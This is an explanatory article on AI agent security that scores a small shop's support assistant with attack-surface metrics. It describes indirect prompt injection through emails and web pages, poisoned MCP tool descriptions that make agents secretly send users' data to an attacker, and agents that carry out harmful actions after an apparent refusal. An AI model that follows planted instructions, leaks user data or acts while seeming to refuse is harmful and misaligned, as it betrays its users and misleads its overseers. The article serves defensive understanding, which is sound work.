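# How tools, filters and memory widen the attack surface of a simple AI agent

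## The minimal agent loop and what attack surface means

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps. The model takes in text and produces more text, but it cannot open a file, search a website or send a message by itself. The program provides these abilities through tools, which are functions it runs when the model's output calls for them. After running a tool, the program gives the model the result and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends.

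Developers seldom give an agent just one tool. They add tools that read web pages and email, tools that spend money, filters that screen incoming text, components that check the agent's work, and memory that lasts between sessions. Each addition makes the agent more useful, but it may also give an outsider a new place to put text or a new effect to trigger. In security engineering, a system's attack surface is the set of parts through which an attacker can send data in, get data out or cause an effect. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) divide a single agent into its model, memory, reasoning patterns, tools and protective "guardrails", and argue that each is a dual-use interface, meaning that making it more capable also enlarges the attack surface. Testing that claim requires a baseline, and the simplest is an agent with one harmless tool.

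### One request through the loop

Take a small shop that sells kettles and coffee machines and answers its customers through a support inbox. Its developer builds an assistant for the staff. In the first version the assistant cannot see the inbox at all. It has a single tool, `lookup_manual`, which searches the shop's own product manual and returns the paragraph that fits best. The agent loop, the part of the program that calls the model over and over, takes about ten lines:

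```
context = developer_instructions + tool_description + user_message
repeat up to 20 times:
    output = call_model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user
        stop
    result = run_tool(output.tool_call)
    context = context + result
report failure to the user
```

The variable `context` holds all the text that the program gives the model at one step. Suppose a customer has written to ask whether vinegar is safe for descaling the K2 kettle, and an employee types that question into the assistant. The program puts the developer's instructions (answer from the manual, and admit it when the manual has no answer), a description of `lookup_manual`, and the employee's question into `context` and calls the model. The model returns a structured request to run `lookup_manual` with the words "K2 descaling". The program adds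 that request to `context`, runs the search, and appends the paragraph it finds, which recommends citric acid and warns that vinegar damages the kettle's seal. Then it calls the model again. This time the model returns two sentences of plain text for the employee. They contain no tool call, so the program shows them and stops.

Commercial agents are more complex but use the same basic loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, describes the same division of labour, in which the model emits a structured request, the developer's code (or Anthropic's servers) runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, the "stop reason" at the end of each model call determines the next step, according to the documentation page *Agent Loop*. On "end turn" the loop exits with the final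 message, and on "tool use" it runs the requested tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is OpenAI's own account of the loop inside its coding agent, Codex CLI. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) described such a loop as common to all AI agents.

Two properties of the ten lines matter for security. First, everything the agent does beyond producing text passes through `run_tool`, so a developer has one obvious place to restrict what the agent can do. Second, the model retains nothing between calls, so its only information about the task at the second call, including who asked for what, is whatever the program put in `context`.

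### One stream of text

By the second call, the context of the shop's assistant holds text from four origins: the developer, the employee, the model itself and the manual. Write these pieces as *s* (instructions and tool description), *u* (the question), *a* (the model's earlier output) and *r* (the tool's result). The program joins them end to end and the model computes

p(next token | *s* ∥ *u* ∥ *a* ∥ *r*),

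where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and ∥ means "followed by". The function has one argument. No separate slot exists for text that the model must obey and text that it must only read.

A database can keep commands separate from data. In an SQL injection, a decades-old kind of attack on websites, an attacker types database code into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no way to make this separation. Inside the model, in that account, "there is only ever 'next token'", so attacks that rely on confusing data with instructions may never be fully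 preventable.

Developers do label outside material as data, and model makers train their models to give the developer's instructions priority. David C grants that such techniques make attacks harder, but he sees them all as attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The labels can also be coarse. In the agent software that Anthropic documents, the program returns a tool's result to the model in a "user message", the same type of message that carries anything the user types while the loop is running. *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling what tool-using agents may do, similarly attributes the problem to outside text being in the context from which the model generates its actions, which lets something the agent has merely read redirect what it does next.

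Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) brought the term, coined that year, into wide use. It described a demonstration in which Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to output something else, and the model followed it.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the system. Early work mainly considered this case. Perez and colleagues, for instance, showed that users could hijack the purpose of an application built on GPT-3 or extract its hidden instructions. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in material that the agent reads, and the user may be innocent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this concept in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointing out that earlier work had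 assumed the user was the one prompting the model. An attacker can plant text in a web page or email that a stranger's assistant will later retrieve, without having any access to that assistant. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on their own test applications built on GPT-4. They also made the lasting comparison that, for a model with retrieval, *processing* untrusted text is much like *executing* untrusted code. Their demonstrations showed that the attack was possible against real products. Finding out how often it succeeds took later measurements on agents that read outside text.

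Neither kind of injection seems to be much of a threat to the shop's first assistant. An employee who injects instructions directly gains little, since the assistant can only read a manual that the employee could open anyway. An indirect injection would have to be in the manual, which the shop wrote. But an outsider's text can still get in through an employee. Greshake and colleagues list "user-driven" injections, in which an attacker gets the user to enter the text, for example by copying it from a website. Similarly, an employee in a hurry might paste a customer's whole email into the question box, and the customer's words would then enter the context as part of the employee's message.

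Text can do damage without containing an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) separates "attribution confusion", where the agent cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from ones planted in data, from "judgment manipulation", where the agent treats the data as data but still reaches the conclusion an attacker wanted. The paper writes the agent's decision as J(*q*, *d*), where *q* is the user's query and *d* is the untrusted material, and requires that only the task-relevant content of *d* affect J. If someone changed "citric acid" to "vinegar" in the manual, the assistant would pass on ruinous advice without any injection, and even a perfect separation of data from instructions would not prevent it.

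### What the bare loop takes for granted

A component makes a trust assumption when it relies on something about its inputs, its author or the other components without checking it. The ten lines contain no checks, so the developer who runs them relies on many such assumptions.

The program reads the developer's instructions from a file and uses whatever the file contains, including any changes made by somebody else who can edit it. The user is whoever types into the window. There may be a login page, but the loop itself doesn't check who is asking or why. The developer also assumes that the model will follow the instructions when other text in the context conflicts with them, and that nobody tampered with the model before it reached the shop. Neither is certain. Wibowo and Polyzos cite work in which a handful of training examples undid a model's safety training, or planted a hidden behaviour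 that a particular trigger sets off.

The agent also depends on `lookup_manual` doing what its description says, and the model reads that description as part of its context at every step. This matters little when one developer writes both the tool and the description. It matters more when the tool comes from an outside supplier, because the description is then also text written by a stranger. Finally, the agent depends on the data behind the tool, since the loop appends the manual's paragraph to the context without checking who wrote it or whether it is accurate.

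These assumptions hold fairly well in the shop's first version, mainly because each depends on someone the shop employs or pays. An outsider would first need a staff login, permission to change files, or an employee who unknowingly pastes in the attacker's text. A successful attack would produce a wrong answer on one employee's screen, though the employee might then repeat it to a customer.

### Attack surface as a definition

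"Somewhere new to put text" is vague, which makes it hard to tell whether a given addition widened the attack surface or by how much. Software engineers had the same difficulty with operating systems twenty years earlier. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea of attack surface informally for Windows, and Howard, Pincus and Wing developed it in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* in 2003. They objected to judging security by counting bugs, because the count misses bugs nobody has found, perhaps including the one an attacker will use, and treats trivial and disastrous bugs alike. They instead counted opportunities for attack, covering twenty kinds of feature such as open network sockets, services running with administrator rights and enabled guest accounts. They weighted each instance and added up the weights. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server enabled scored 598.3, and 395.4 after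 an administrator had applied Microsoft's security checklist. The lower score was consistent with users' experience that machines set up in that stricter way escaped the Code Red worm.

The list of features and the weights came from Howard's expertise and from the history of attacks on Windows. When Manadhata and Wing tried the method on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to choose either and gave every kind of feature the same weight. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaced the expert's list with a definition that applies to any program.

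They start with a system *s* and its environment, which consists of a user *U*, a store of data *D* and a set *T* of other systems. *U* plays the adversary. An attack of the kind they model must either send data into *s* or receive data from it, so they collect whatever makes that possible:

- *M*, the entry points and exit points. A method (a function in the system's code) is a direct entry point if it receives data from the user, from another system or from the data store, and an indirect one if it receives such data from another method of *s*. Exit points are the mirror image, for data going out.
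- *C*, the channels by which the user or another system connects to *s*, such as network sockets.
- *I*, the untrusted data items. These are persistent items, such as files or database records, that are visible to both the system and the user across separate runs, and that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes.

The attack surface of *s* is the triple ⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩. Items in *I* are called "untrusted" regardless of their contents. A configuration file that only the owner can edit belongs to *I* because it persists and the program reads it. How hard the file is to reach is scored later. The definition also includes the environment, so the same code can have different attack surfaces in different environments.

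One system has a larger attack surface than another, in this sense, if each of its three sets contains everything in the other's corresponding set and at least one contains something more. Manadhata and Wing prove that, with the environment and everything else equal, the larger system admits strictly more potential attacks. In their proof, system A is system B plus one extra method *m*. Every sequence of actions possible in B is also possible in A. Since *m* is an entry or exit point, A also has at least one sequence that runs through *m*, which B lacks. So the attacks on A include all those on B and at least one more. Manadhata and Wing conclude that a new version that only adds resources has a larger attack surface, and that its developers should at least add them knowingly.

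The theorem fits the growth of an agent well, but it is weaker than it sounds. In this model, a "potential attack" is *any* sequence in which data enters or leaves the system, including every ordinary use. The theorem establishes that every addition increases exposure, but the increase could be anywhere from trivial to ruinous.

### Putting numbers on it

To measure the cost, Manadhata and Wing give each resource a damage potential-effort ratio, written *der*. Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do by using the resource. Effort is the work of getting the access rights needed to use it. The measure of the attack surface is three sums, one for each set:

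⟨ Σ*m*∈*M* der(*m*), Σ*c*∈*C* der(*c*), Σ*d*∈*I* der(*d*) ⟩

A dangerous resource adds a lot to the attack surface if it is open to everyone, and less if it is behind an administrator's password. The Sasser worm shows the effect of the fraction's denominator. It exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. It did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators.

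The derivation uses a formula from risk analysis, in which total risk is the sum over events of probability times consequence. Here the consequence is *der*, and the probability is the chance that the resource has a flaw an attacker can exploit. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance, so Manadhata and Wing set it to 1 everywhere, which assumes that every method has an exploitable flaw, known or not. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic for ordinary code, but it is nearly accurate for the line `call_model(context)` if David C is right that confusion between data and instructions is inherent in how the models work.

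*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) compares two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. Courier used 74 files that only root, the system's most powerful account, could access (effort 5), 13 that needed an ordinary login (effort 3) and 53 open to everyone (effort 1). All had damage potential 1, so dividing by effort gives a data sum of 74/5 + 13/3 + 53/1 = 72.13. The 53 open files account for nearly three quarters of it. The full triples, for methods, channels and data, were ⟨522.00, 2.25, 72.13⟩ for Courier and ⟨383.60, 3.25, 66.50⟩ for Cyrus, so Cyrus is less exposed in methods and data but more exposed in channels. (The terms printed for Courier's methods add up to 473.67, not 522.00, but Courier's figure is larger either way.) The method gives no overall winner, so an administrator has to judge which of the three matters most for their machine.

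Some evidence supports the choice of factors in the ratio. Manadhata and colleagues found in 110 Microsoft security bulletins that flaws in more privileged methods tended to get higher severity ratings, while flaws that required more access rights tended to get lower ones. In a survey of twenty experienced system administrators, 70 per cent agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, and 20 per cent disagreed. The administrators were divided over whether a channel's protocol or a file's type indicates potential damage. Several objected that the damage depends on the method that processes the data, and the researchers concede that it may be better to give all channels and data items a damage potential of 1.

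### The shop's assistant, scored

The triple for the bare loop is below, with scores invented for illustration. Damage potential is 1 throughout, because the worst any part of the assistant can do is put wrong or unwanted text on a screen. Effort is 1 for anything that anyone on the internet can reach, 2 for anything that requires a staff login, and 4 for anything that requires the owner's login. For the files, effort reflects the access needed to change them.

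| Resource | Set | Damage potential | Effort | der |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the developer's instructions | *M* | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Receive the employee's question | *M* | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Call the model | *M* | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Run `lookup_manual` | *M* | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Show the answer | *M* | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Staff chat window | *C* | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| File with the instructions and tool description | *I* | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
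| Product manual | *I* | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The measure is ⟨2.25, 0.5, 0.5⟩. The call to the model counts as an indirect entry point here because it receives the question and the manual's text from other parts of the program. This assumes the model is part of the shop's own system. If the shop rents the model from a provider over the internet, as most small firms would, the call becomes a direct entry and exit point, and the connection to the provider adds a channel.

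Suppose the shop now puts the same chat window on its public website so that customers can ask about kettles themselves. The code stays the same, but the effort falls from 2 to 1 for both the window and the four methods behind it, and the measure rises to ⟨4.25, 1, 0.5⟩. The assumption that the user is an employee no longer holds, so any visitor can try direct injection, which was a minor concern before.

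Research on agents often uses the term more loosely than this. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, defines an attack surface as a single interface through which an adversary can influence an agent's behaviour, given a certain level of access, so one agent has several attack surfaces. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorts attacks by entry point and counts how many of 74 papers used each. Among the agent-specific entry points, tool responses were the most common, with 24 papers, followed by documents retrieved from a knowledge base with 17 and messages between agents with 5. These counts show how often researchers studied each entry point, which may not match how dangerous it is. Both usages focus on ways into the agent, while the older definition gives equal weight to ways out, which is an advantage for an agent that can send things or pay for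 things.

### What the sums leave out

Manadhata and Wing's attack surface measurement describes how much an attacker could do, and how easily, if the system has flaws. They are explicit that it does not indicate how many bugs the system has. A developer can lower the measurement without fixing any bugs, by removing a feature or putting it behind a login, and fixing a hundred bugs may barely change it.

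The figure also depends on scores that somebody has to choose. Manadhata and colleagues tested this on two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, by varying the gaps between the scores for successive levels of privilege and of access. With a small gap for privilege and a large one for access, ProFTPD's methods were less exposed, scoring 349.7 to Wu-FTPD's 444.6. With a large gap for privilege and a moderate one for access, ProFTPD's methods were more exposed, scoring 1,785.3 to 1,672.1, although neither server had changed. The scores for the shop's assistant are invented and should be trusted even less; they are there to make a before-and-after comparison explicit. The model does not cover some attacks, such as side channels, where an attacker learns secrets from things like timing. It also does not account for the attacker's skill and resources.

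Adding up the ratios also hides extreme ones. Manadhata and Wing give the example of a system with a thousand entry points of ratio 1, which measures larger than a system with a single entry point of ratio 999, although most people would rather defend the first. They reply that one should compare only similar systems, where such lopsided cases do not arise. That is reasonable for two mail servers but less so for agents, since a tool that issues refunds is an extreme item next to a tool that searches a manual. Comparing the assistant before and after one addition is still sound, because an addition can only enlarge the total, but choosing between two different additions by their totals is riskier. *MATRA* (2026), which models the attack surface of the personal assistant OpenClaw, addresses this by assessing controls both by the risk along the attacker's easiest path and by the exposure across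 all feasible paths.

For agents, the most important thing a sum omits is how its terms interact. Howard and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own measure, which counted sockets and services separately and so could not distinguish a socket opened by an administrator's service from a less dangerous one opened by an ordinary user's. They also described two systems with equal totals, each exposed through only one kind of feature, but not the same kind, and warned against drawing conclusions from the equal totals. An agent's resources can all interact through its context. A tool that reads strangers' email and a tool that pays refunds would each add a term to the first sum, but no term would record that text in an email can now trigger a refund.

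## Tools that bring outside text into the loop

The shop's first assistant cannot see the support inbox, so employees copy customers' questions into it by hand. To save them the trouble, the developer adds two tools. `read_email` returns a message from the inbox, and `read_page` returns the text of a web page. Neither tool can send, buy or change anything, and the ten-line loop stays the same.

Both tools return text written by people outside the shop. Anyone who knows the support address can put text in the inbox, and the shop can't close it to strangers because customers need to write in. A web page contains text from the site's owner and often from other people, such as those who post reviews or comments.

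### One email through the loop

Suppose an employee types "Draft a reply to the latest message about a leaking K2". The model first outputs a call to `read_email`, and the program fetches the message and appends it to the context. The customer writes that her kettle began to leak after she followed a descaling guide. She gives the guide's web address and asks for a new seal. The model calls `read_page` with that address, and the program appends the guide, which recommends vinegar. The model then calls `lookup_manual`, finds the warning about vinegar, and drafts a reply that explains the leak.

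At the fourth and last call, the model computes its output from

*s* ∥ *u* ∥ *a*₁ ∥ *r*₁ ∥ *a*₂ ∥ *r*₂ ∥ *a*₃ ∥ *r*₃,

where *s* is the developer's text, *u* the employee's request, each *a* a tool call, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ the email, the guide and the paragraph from the manual. The request is about ten words long and the guide may run to several thousand, so outsiders wrote most of what the model reads. They also affected the run well before the draft. The model opened the guide because the customer's email mentioned it, which means that one stranger decided which other stranger's text entered the context next. The employee may see only the finished reply.

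The invented scores used for the bare loop can also be applied to this change. `read_email` and `read_page` each add an entry point with effort 1, since anyone on the internet can write the text they return. Each also adds a channel, and the inbox adds a persistent data item. Outsiders' text now also reaches three older methods, which are the call to the model, the manual search (the model picks its search words after reading the email) and the displayed answer, so the effort for each falls from 2 to 1. The measure rises from ⟨2.25, 0.5, 0.5⟩ to ⟨5.75, 2.5, 1.5⟩, compared with ⟨4.25, 1, 0.5⟩ for the version with a chat window on the public website. By this reckoning, an assistant that only employees can use but that reads strangers' email is more exposed than one that strangers can talk to directly.

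Damage potential stays at 1 throughout that comparison, which slightly understates the damage `read_page` can do. Requesting a page sends the address to the site's owner, and an address can contain other text, so the tool can also send data out.

### What the model has to get right

A rule to ignore every instruction in an email would make the assistant useless, because people write to a support inbox to ask for things. The customer's request for a new seal is the most important sentence in her message. The model has to address that request in the reply while taking instructions only from the employee and the developer. If the email also contains a line that claims to come from the shop's owner, the model has to treat that line as coming from the customer. The program has a record of which tool returned which text, but as the previous section explained, it can pass that information to the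 model only as more text.

The model must also judge whether the content is reliable. The descaling guide was not an attack and contained no instructions to the assistant, and its author probably believed it. If the model had not checked the manual, it might have repeated the advice about vinegar to the next customer. That would be the same failure as the judgment manipulation described earlier, but without any intent to harm.

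Finally, the model has to get this right at every call. An instruction in the email could take effect at the second call, when the model chooses which page to open, or at the fourth, when it writes the reply. Each additional page adds text to the context, and all of it stays there until the task ends.

An attacker can also exploit a model's mistakes at scale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, one planted text on a public page or in a shared document can affect any agent that processes it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes. An outsider needed an employee to paste the text into the shop's first assistant, but can reach this one without knowing that the shop exists.

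### How often injections succeed

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack leading models with planted text. It built the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from the winning entries, working with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The scenarios involve coding, calling tools, and operating a computer through its screen. In each one, the attacker tries to get the model to take an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment. The builders removed duplicates and kept the attacks that worked on many different models.

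The July 2026 version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic reported the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts. For Claude Opus 5, it was 0.2 per cent with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. Muse Spark was the most robust model from another company, at 16.5 per cent within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 3.1 per cent rate with one attempt, which was higher than the rate for Opus 5 within 15.

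By September, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reported an attack success rate for Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1 per cent with one attempt and 1.0 per cent within 15. The table gives the rates within 15 attempts for both versions. The July figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

| Model | July version | September version |
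|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Best model from another company | 16.5% (Muse Spark) | 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

The breakdown by type of task is encouraging for an assistant like the shop's. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1 per cent of cases where it operated a computer through the screen, in 0.3 per cent of coding cases, and in none of the cases where it called tools. Such rates are based on very few successful attacks. Only five attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 7,124 runs, so two or three more would have raised the single-attempt rate by about half.

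The gap between companies is large, though the conditions were not identical. In both versions, the Claude models ran without protections against prompt injection, while other companies' models ran through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Fable 5.1 already has a successor, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

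### What a fixed set of attacks can show

Opus 5 did not change between July and September, but its measured attack success rate more than doubled, as did Fable 5's. Both the set of attacks and the test conditions had changed. From September, some requests that triggered Anthropic's classifiers for cybersecurity or biology went to an older model. Anthropic found that this redirection did not make the attacks on Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 succeed more often, so the new attacks are the likelier cause. The 2.0 per cent figure for Opus 5 was its result against one collection of attacks under one set of conditions, not the probability that the next hostile email would succeed.

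A fixed benchmark is good for comparing models because each faces the same attacks, but the comparison can be unfair if the attacks were designed against only some of the models. Competitors in Gray Swan's contests tailor their attacks to the models in the contest, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't included. Anthropic's September comparison therefore leaves out the contest models.

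Rankings also depend on the setting, so a developer who chose a model for a browsing agent from benchmark results could pick the less robust one. On the July benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6 per cent of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also tested both models in 129 web-browsing environments, with professional testers making ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, the order reversed, with 29.7 per cent of attempts succeeding against Mythos 5 and 0.93 per cent against Sonnet 5.

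The most serious limit is that a fixed attack cannot adapt to the model it faces, as an attacker who knows the defence can. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, gives some idea of the difference. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. In the September tests, without the filters that look for injections, 2.68 per cent of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, with at least one success in 27 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks. Against the same model in the same scenarios, 90.93 per cent of that version's attempts succeeded, with at least one success in all 40.

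Anthropic reasonably calls this a highly permissive threat model, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used for the test. Someone who emails a kettle shop has no copy of its assistant to practise on, and two hundred strange messages might attract notice. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts on Fable 5.1, but every success came from a request that a classifier had redirected to Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Still, a success rate near zero for known attacks evidently doesn't rule out a rate near 90 per cent for new ones. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, much as David C argued.

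Benchmarks of this kind also become less useful over time. Anthropic retired an earlier one from Gray Swan because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores barely distinguished them. To estimate how often something will go wrong, the shop needs both the attack success rate and the number of its incoming emails that contain an attack, and no benchmark can provide the second figure.

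### Tool descriptions are incoming text too

An email enters the context only when the agent opens it, whereas a tool's description is there from the first call. Until now the shop's developer has written every description, but the shop may also connect a tool from an outside supplier, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools. The supplier runs an MCP server, a program that provides a list of its tools in a fixed format, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, the arguments it takes and the kind of result it returns. The program that runs the agent, which MCP calls the host, copies this information into the context beside the descriptions of all the other tools. If the shop adds a courier's server with a tool called `track_parcel`, the courier's description of that tool is in the model's context for every request, including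 those unrelated to parcels.

| Text | Who writes it | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Anyone with the support address | When the agent opens it |
| Web page | The site's owner and people who post there | When the agent opens it |
| Description of the shop's own tool | The developer | At every call |
| Description of an outside tool | The supplier | At every call, even if the agent never uses the tool |
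| Result from an outside tool | The supplier, or whoever provides its data | When the agent uses the tool |

The description of `track_parcel` can affect how the assistant uses `read_email`, because the model chooses each tool call from the whole context and nothing limits a description to its own tool. In ordinary software, a comment in one function has no influence on another. An honest courier might reasonably write that the agent should look up the order number with another tool before it calls `track_parcel`. A dishonest supplier can write an instruction that serves the supplier rather than the user. Researchers call this tool poisoning, and the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated it publicly in 2025.

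### A poisoned description, measured

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, ran controlled tests of one such attack. Their attacker operates an MCP server that the user has enabled, and plants an instruction in the description of one of its tools. The attacker cannot alter other suppliers' tools, see the developer's instructions or intercept traffic to other servers. The attacker wants the agent to finish the user's task normally but, before answering, make one extra call to a logging tool on the attacker's server. That call sends the attacker the user's question, the name of the server that handled it, what that server returned, and the agent's answer. In the shop's case, the courier could receive a customer's email and the draft reply, even though nobody had asked about a parcel.

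The researchers tested four models on 555 requests across five real services: GitHub for software projects, Mapbox for maps, PayPal for payments, YFinance for market data and Playwright for operating a browser. The table shows how often the extra call happened.

| Model | GitHub | Mapbox | PayPal | YFinance | Playwright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.64% | 77.05% | 85.99% | 84.01% | 78.74% |
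| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.51% | 99.86% | 96.19% | 99.46% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.89% | 86.56% | 95.23% | 89.58% | 93.51% |

GPT-5 produced no valid tool calls on YFinance or Playwright, so the attack and the legitimate tasks both scored zero there, which the table shows as dashes. Elsewhere, when the extra call occurred, it included between 76.55 and 95.64 per cent of the four items correctly, depending on the model and service.

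The attack usually had little effect on the user's own task. In 16 of the 18 working combinations, the share of tasks completed changed by no more than 6.63 percentage points. The other two used GPT-5, whose completion rate fell by 21.5 points on GitHub and 18.4 on Mapbox. In most cases, the user would receive the answer they had asked for and have no reason to suspect an attack unless their software displayed each tool call and they read it. Hu and colleagues note that their measurements cannot show whether users would notice.

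The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better. Hu and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in two commercial products, the code editor Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but didn't measure how often it occurred. Gray Swan's figures can't supply that rate, because Anthropic presents that benchmark as a test of instructions hidden in the material an agent processes during a task. The results also depended heavily on the attacker's skill, and testing with only older methods would have made GPT-4o look nearly safe. On GitHub with that model, two injection methods from earlier research induced the extra call less than 5 per cent of the time, against 62.64 per cent for the new one.

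Simple defences made little difference in that same setting. "Prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, reduced the rate to 59.58 per cent, and having a language model audit the descriptions reduced it to 55.38 per cent. A detector trained to spot instructions flagged 91 of 100 poisoned descriptions, but also 85.53 per cent of the harmless ones. This is perhaps to be expected, because an honest description consists largely of instructions about when and how to use a tool, so finding an instruction is weak evidence that the supplier is dishonest.

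### What approval at installation covers

Hosts commonly ask the user to approve a new server before the agent can use it. The shop's owner might read the description of `track_parcel`, find it sensible and click "allow". The owner is then trusting that the model will keep reading the same text they approved.

However, the description comes from the server, which the supplier controls. The supplier could provide an honest description until the shop approves it, then replace it a month later. Someone who broke into the supplier's systems, or a company that bought the supplier, could also replace it. The assistant's context would then contain a description that nobody at the shop had read, even though the assistant's code was the same and the owner had done nothing new.

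A host can close this gap by saving the approved description, comparing it with the server's current one at each connection, and asking the owner to approve it again if they differ. The supplier can still change what `track_parcel` does without changing its description, and each result the tool returns is new outside text that no one could have approved in advance. The comparison also relies on the owner to recognise a bad description the first time, which someone who sells kettles may not know how to do.

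The owner probably thinks of the approval as permission to track parcels, but it also lets the courier write into the context of every task, including those that involve other customers' emails. Hu and colleagues list three conditions for their attack: the user has enabled the attacker's server alongside the one the task needs, the host shows the server's description to the model, and the host lets the agent call the logging tool without a separate decision. The first two hold for any outside tool in ordinary use. The third is up to whoever builds the host, so the researchers recommend that the host, not the model, should authorise such secondary calls.

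### When the user is the attacker

In the attacks described so far, the user was innocent and the hostile text came from elsewhere. Giving a model tools may also change how it responds to a hostile user. Model makers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often test this in plain conversation, so a developer might assume that a model that refuses in chat will also refuse inside an agent.

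Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, tested that assumption by turning a chatbot into a web agent one component at a time. The components came from OpenHands, a widely used open-source agent. For each configuration, they ran ten harmful requests three times each on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, for a total of 30 runs. Human judges recorded a "clear denial" when the model refused and stopped, and a "soft denial" when it refused at some point but still carried out at least one action. They also recorded whether the model produced a workable harmful plan and, where it had a browser, whether it completed the harmful task.

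| Configuration | Clear denials | Runs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 100% | 30 |
| + the request copied into the system prompt | 93.3% | 28 |
| + browser actions generated step by step | 73.3% | 22 |
| + a record of past actions and pages (the full agent) | 53.3% | 16 |

The system prompt is the part of the context that normally holds the developer's instructions. OpenHands also puts the user's goal there, so that the model keeps track of it during a long task. Chiang and colleagues suspect that safety training rarely covers harmful requests in the system prompt. The agent also rewords the goal before putting it there, which can make a request sound milder. When the researchers turned off the rewording in the full agent, clear denials rose from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent, but the share of runs with a harmful plan stayed the same.

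The second addition gave the model a list of browser actions, such as clicking and typing, and had it choose them one at a time. Each action may look harmless on its own. When the model had to write out the whole sequence in advance, clear denials fell only to 83.3 per cent. The last addition was a working browser and what OpenHands calls the event stream, a running record of the agent's actions and the pages' contents. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the longer context makes a harmful request harder to pick out, and that changing pages lead the model to revise its decisions, including its decision to refuse.

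The full agent very probably refused less often than the chatbot, but it is far less certain which component was responsible, and for how much of the drop. The first drop, of 6.7 points, is two runs. If copying the request had no effect, and two of the 60 runs in the first two configurations were going to avoid a clear denial anyway, both would fall in the same configuration about half the time. The second and third drops are six runs each. If all runs were independent, chance would produce gaps that large roughly one time in twelve for the second drop and one in five for the third, but only about once in 60,000 times for the whole fall from 30 to 16. Three runs of the same request are not independent, so the real odds are less extreme.

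The order of the additions matters too. When Chiang and colleagues gave the chatbot the browser actions without copying the request into the system prompt, it still refused all 30 times. Adding the browser actions therefore reduced refusals by either zero or six, depending on what else was present, so a sum that gives each component a fixed weight cannot represent their effect.

On imitation websites modelled on services such as Gmail and LinkedIn, the agent completed the harmful task in 33.3 per cent of runs. The paper's headline figure of 46.6 per cent is higher because it counts every run without any refusal. On real websites, clear denials fell much further, to 10 per cent, but the agent completed the harmful task only once in 30 runs, apparently because real pages were too complicated for it. In seven of those 30 runs it gave a soft denial, so anyone who read only its refusal would have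 missed the actions it took.

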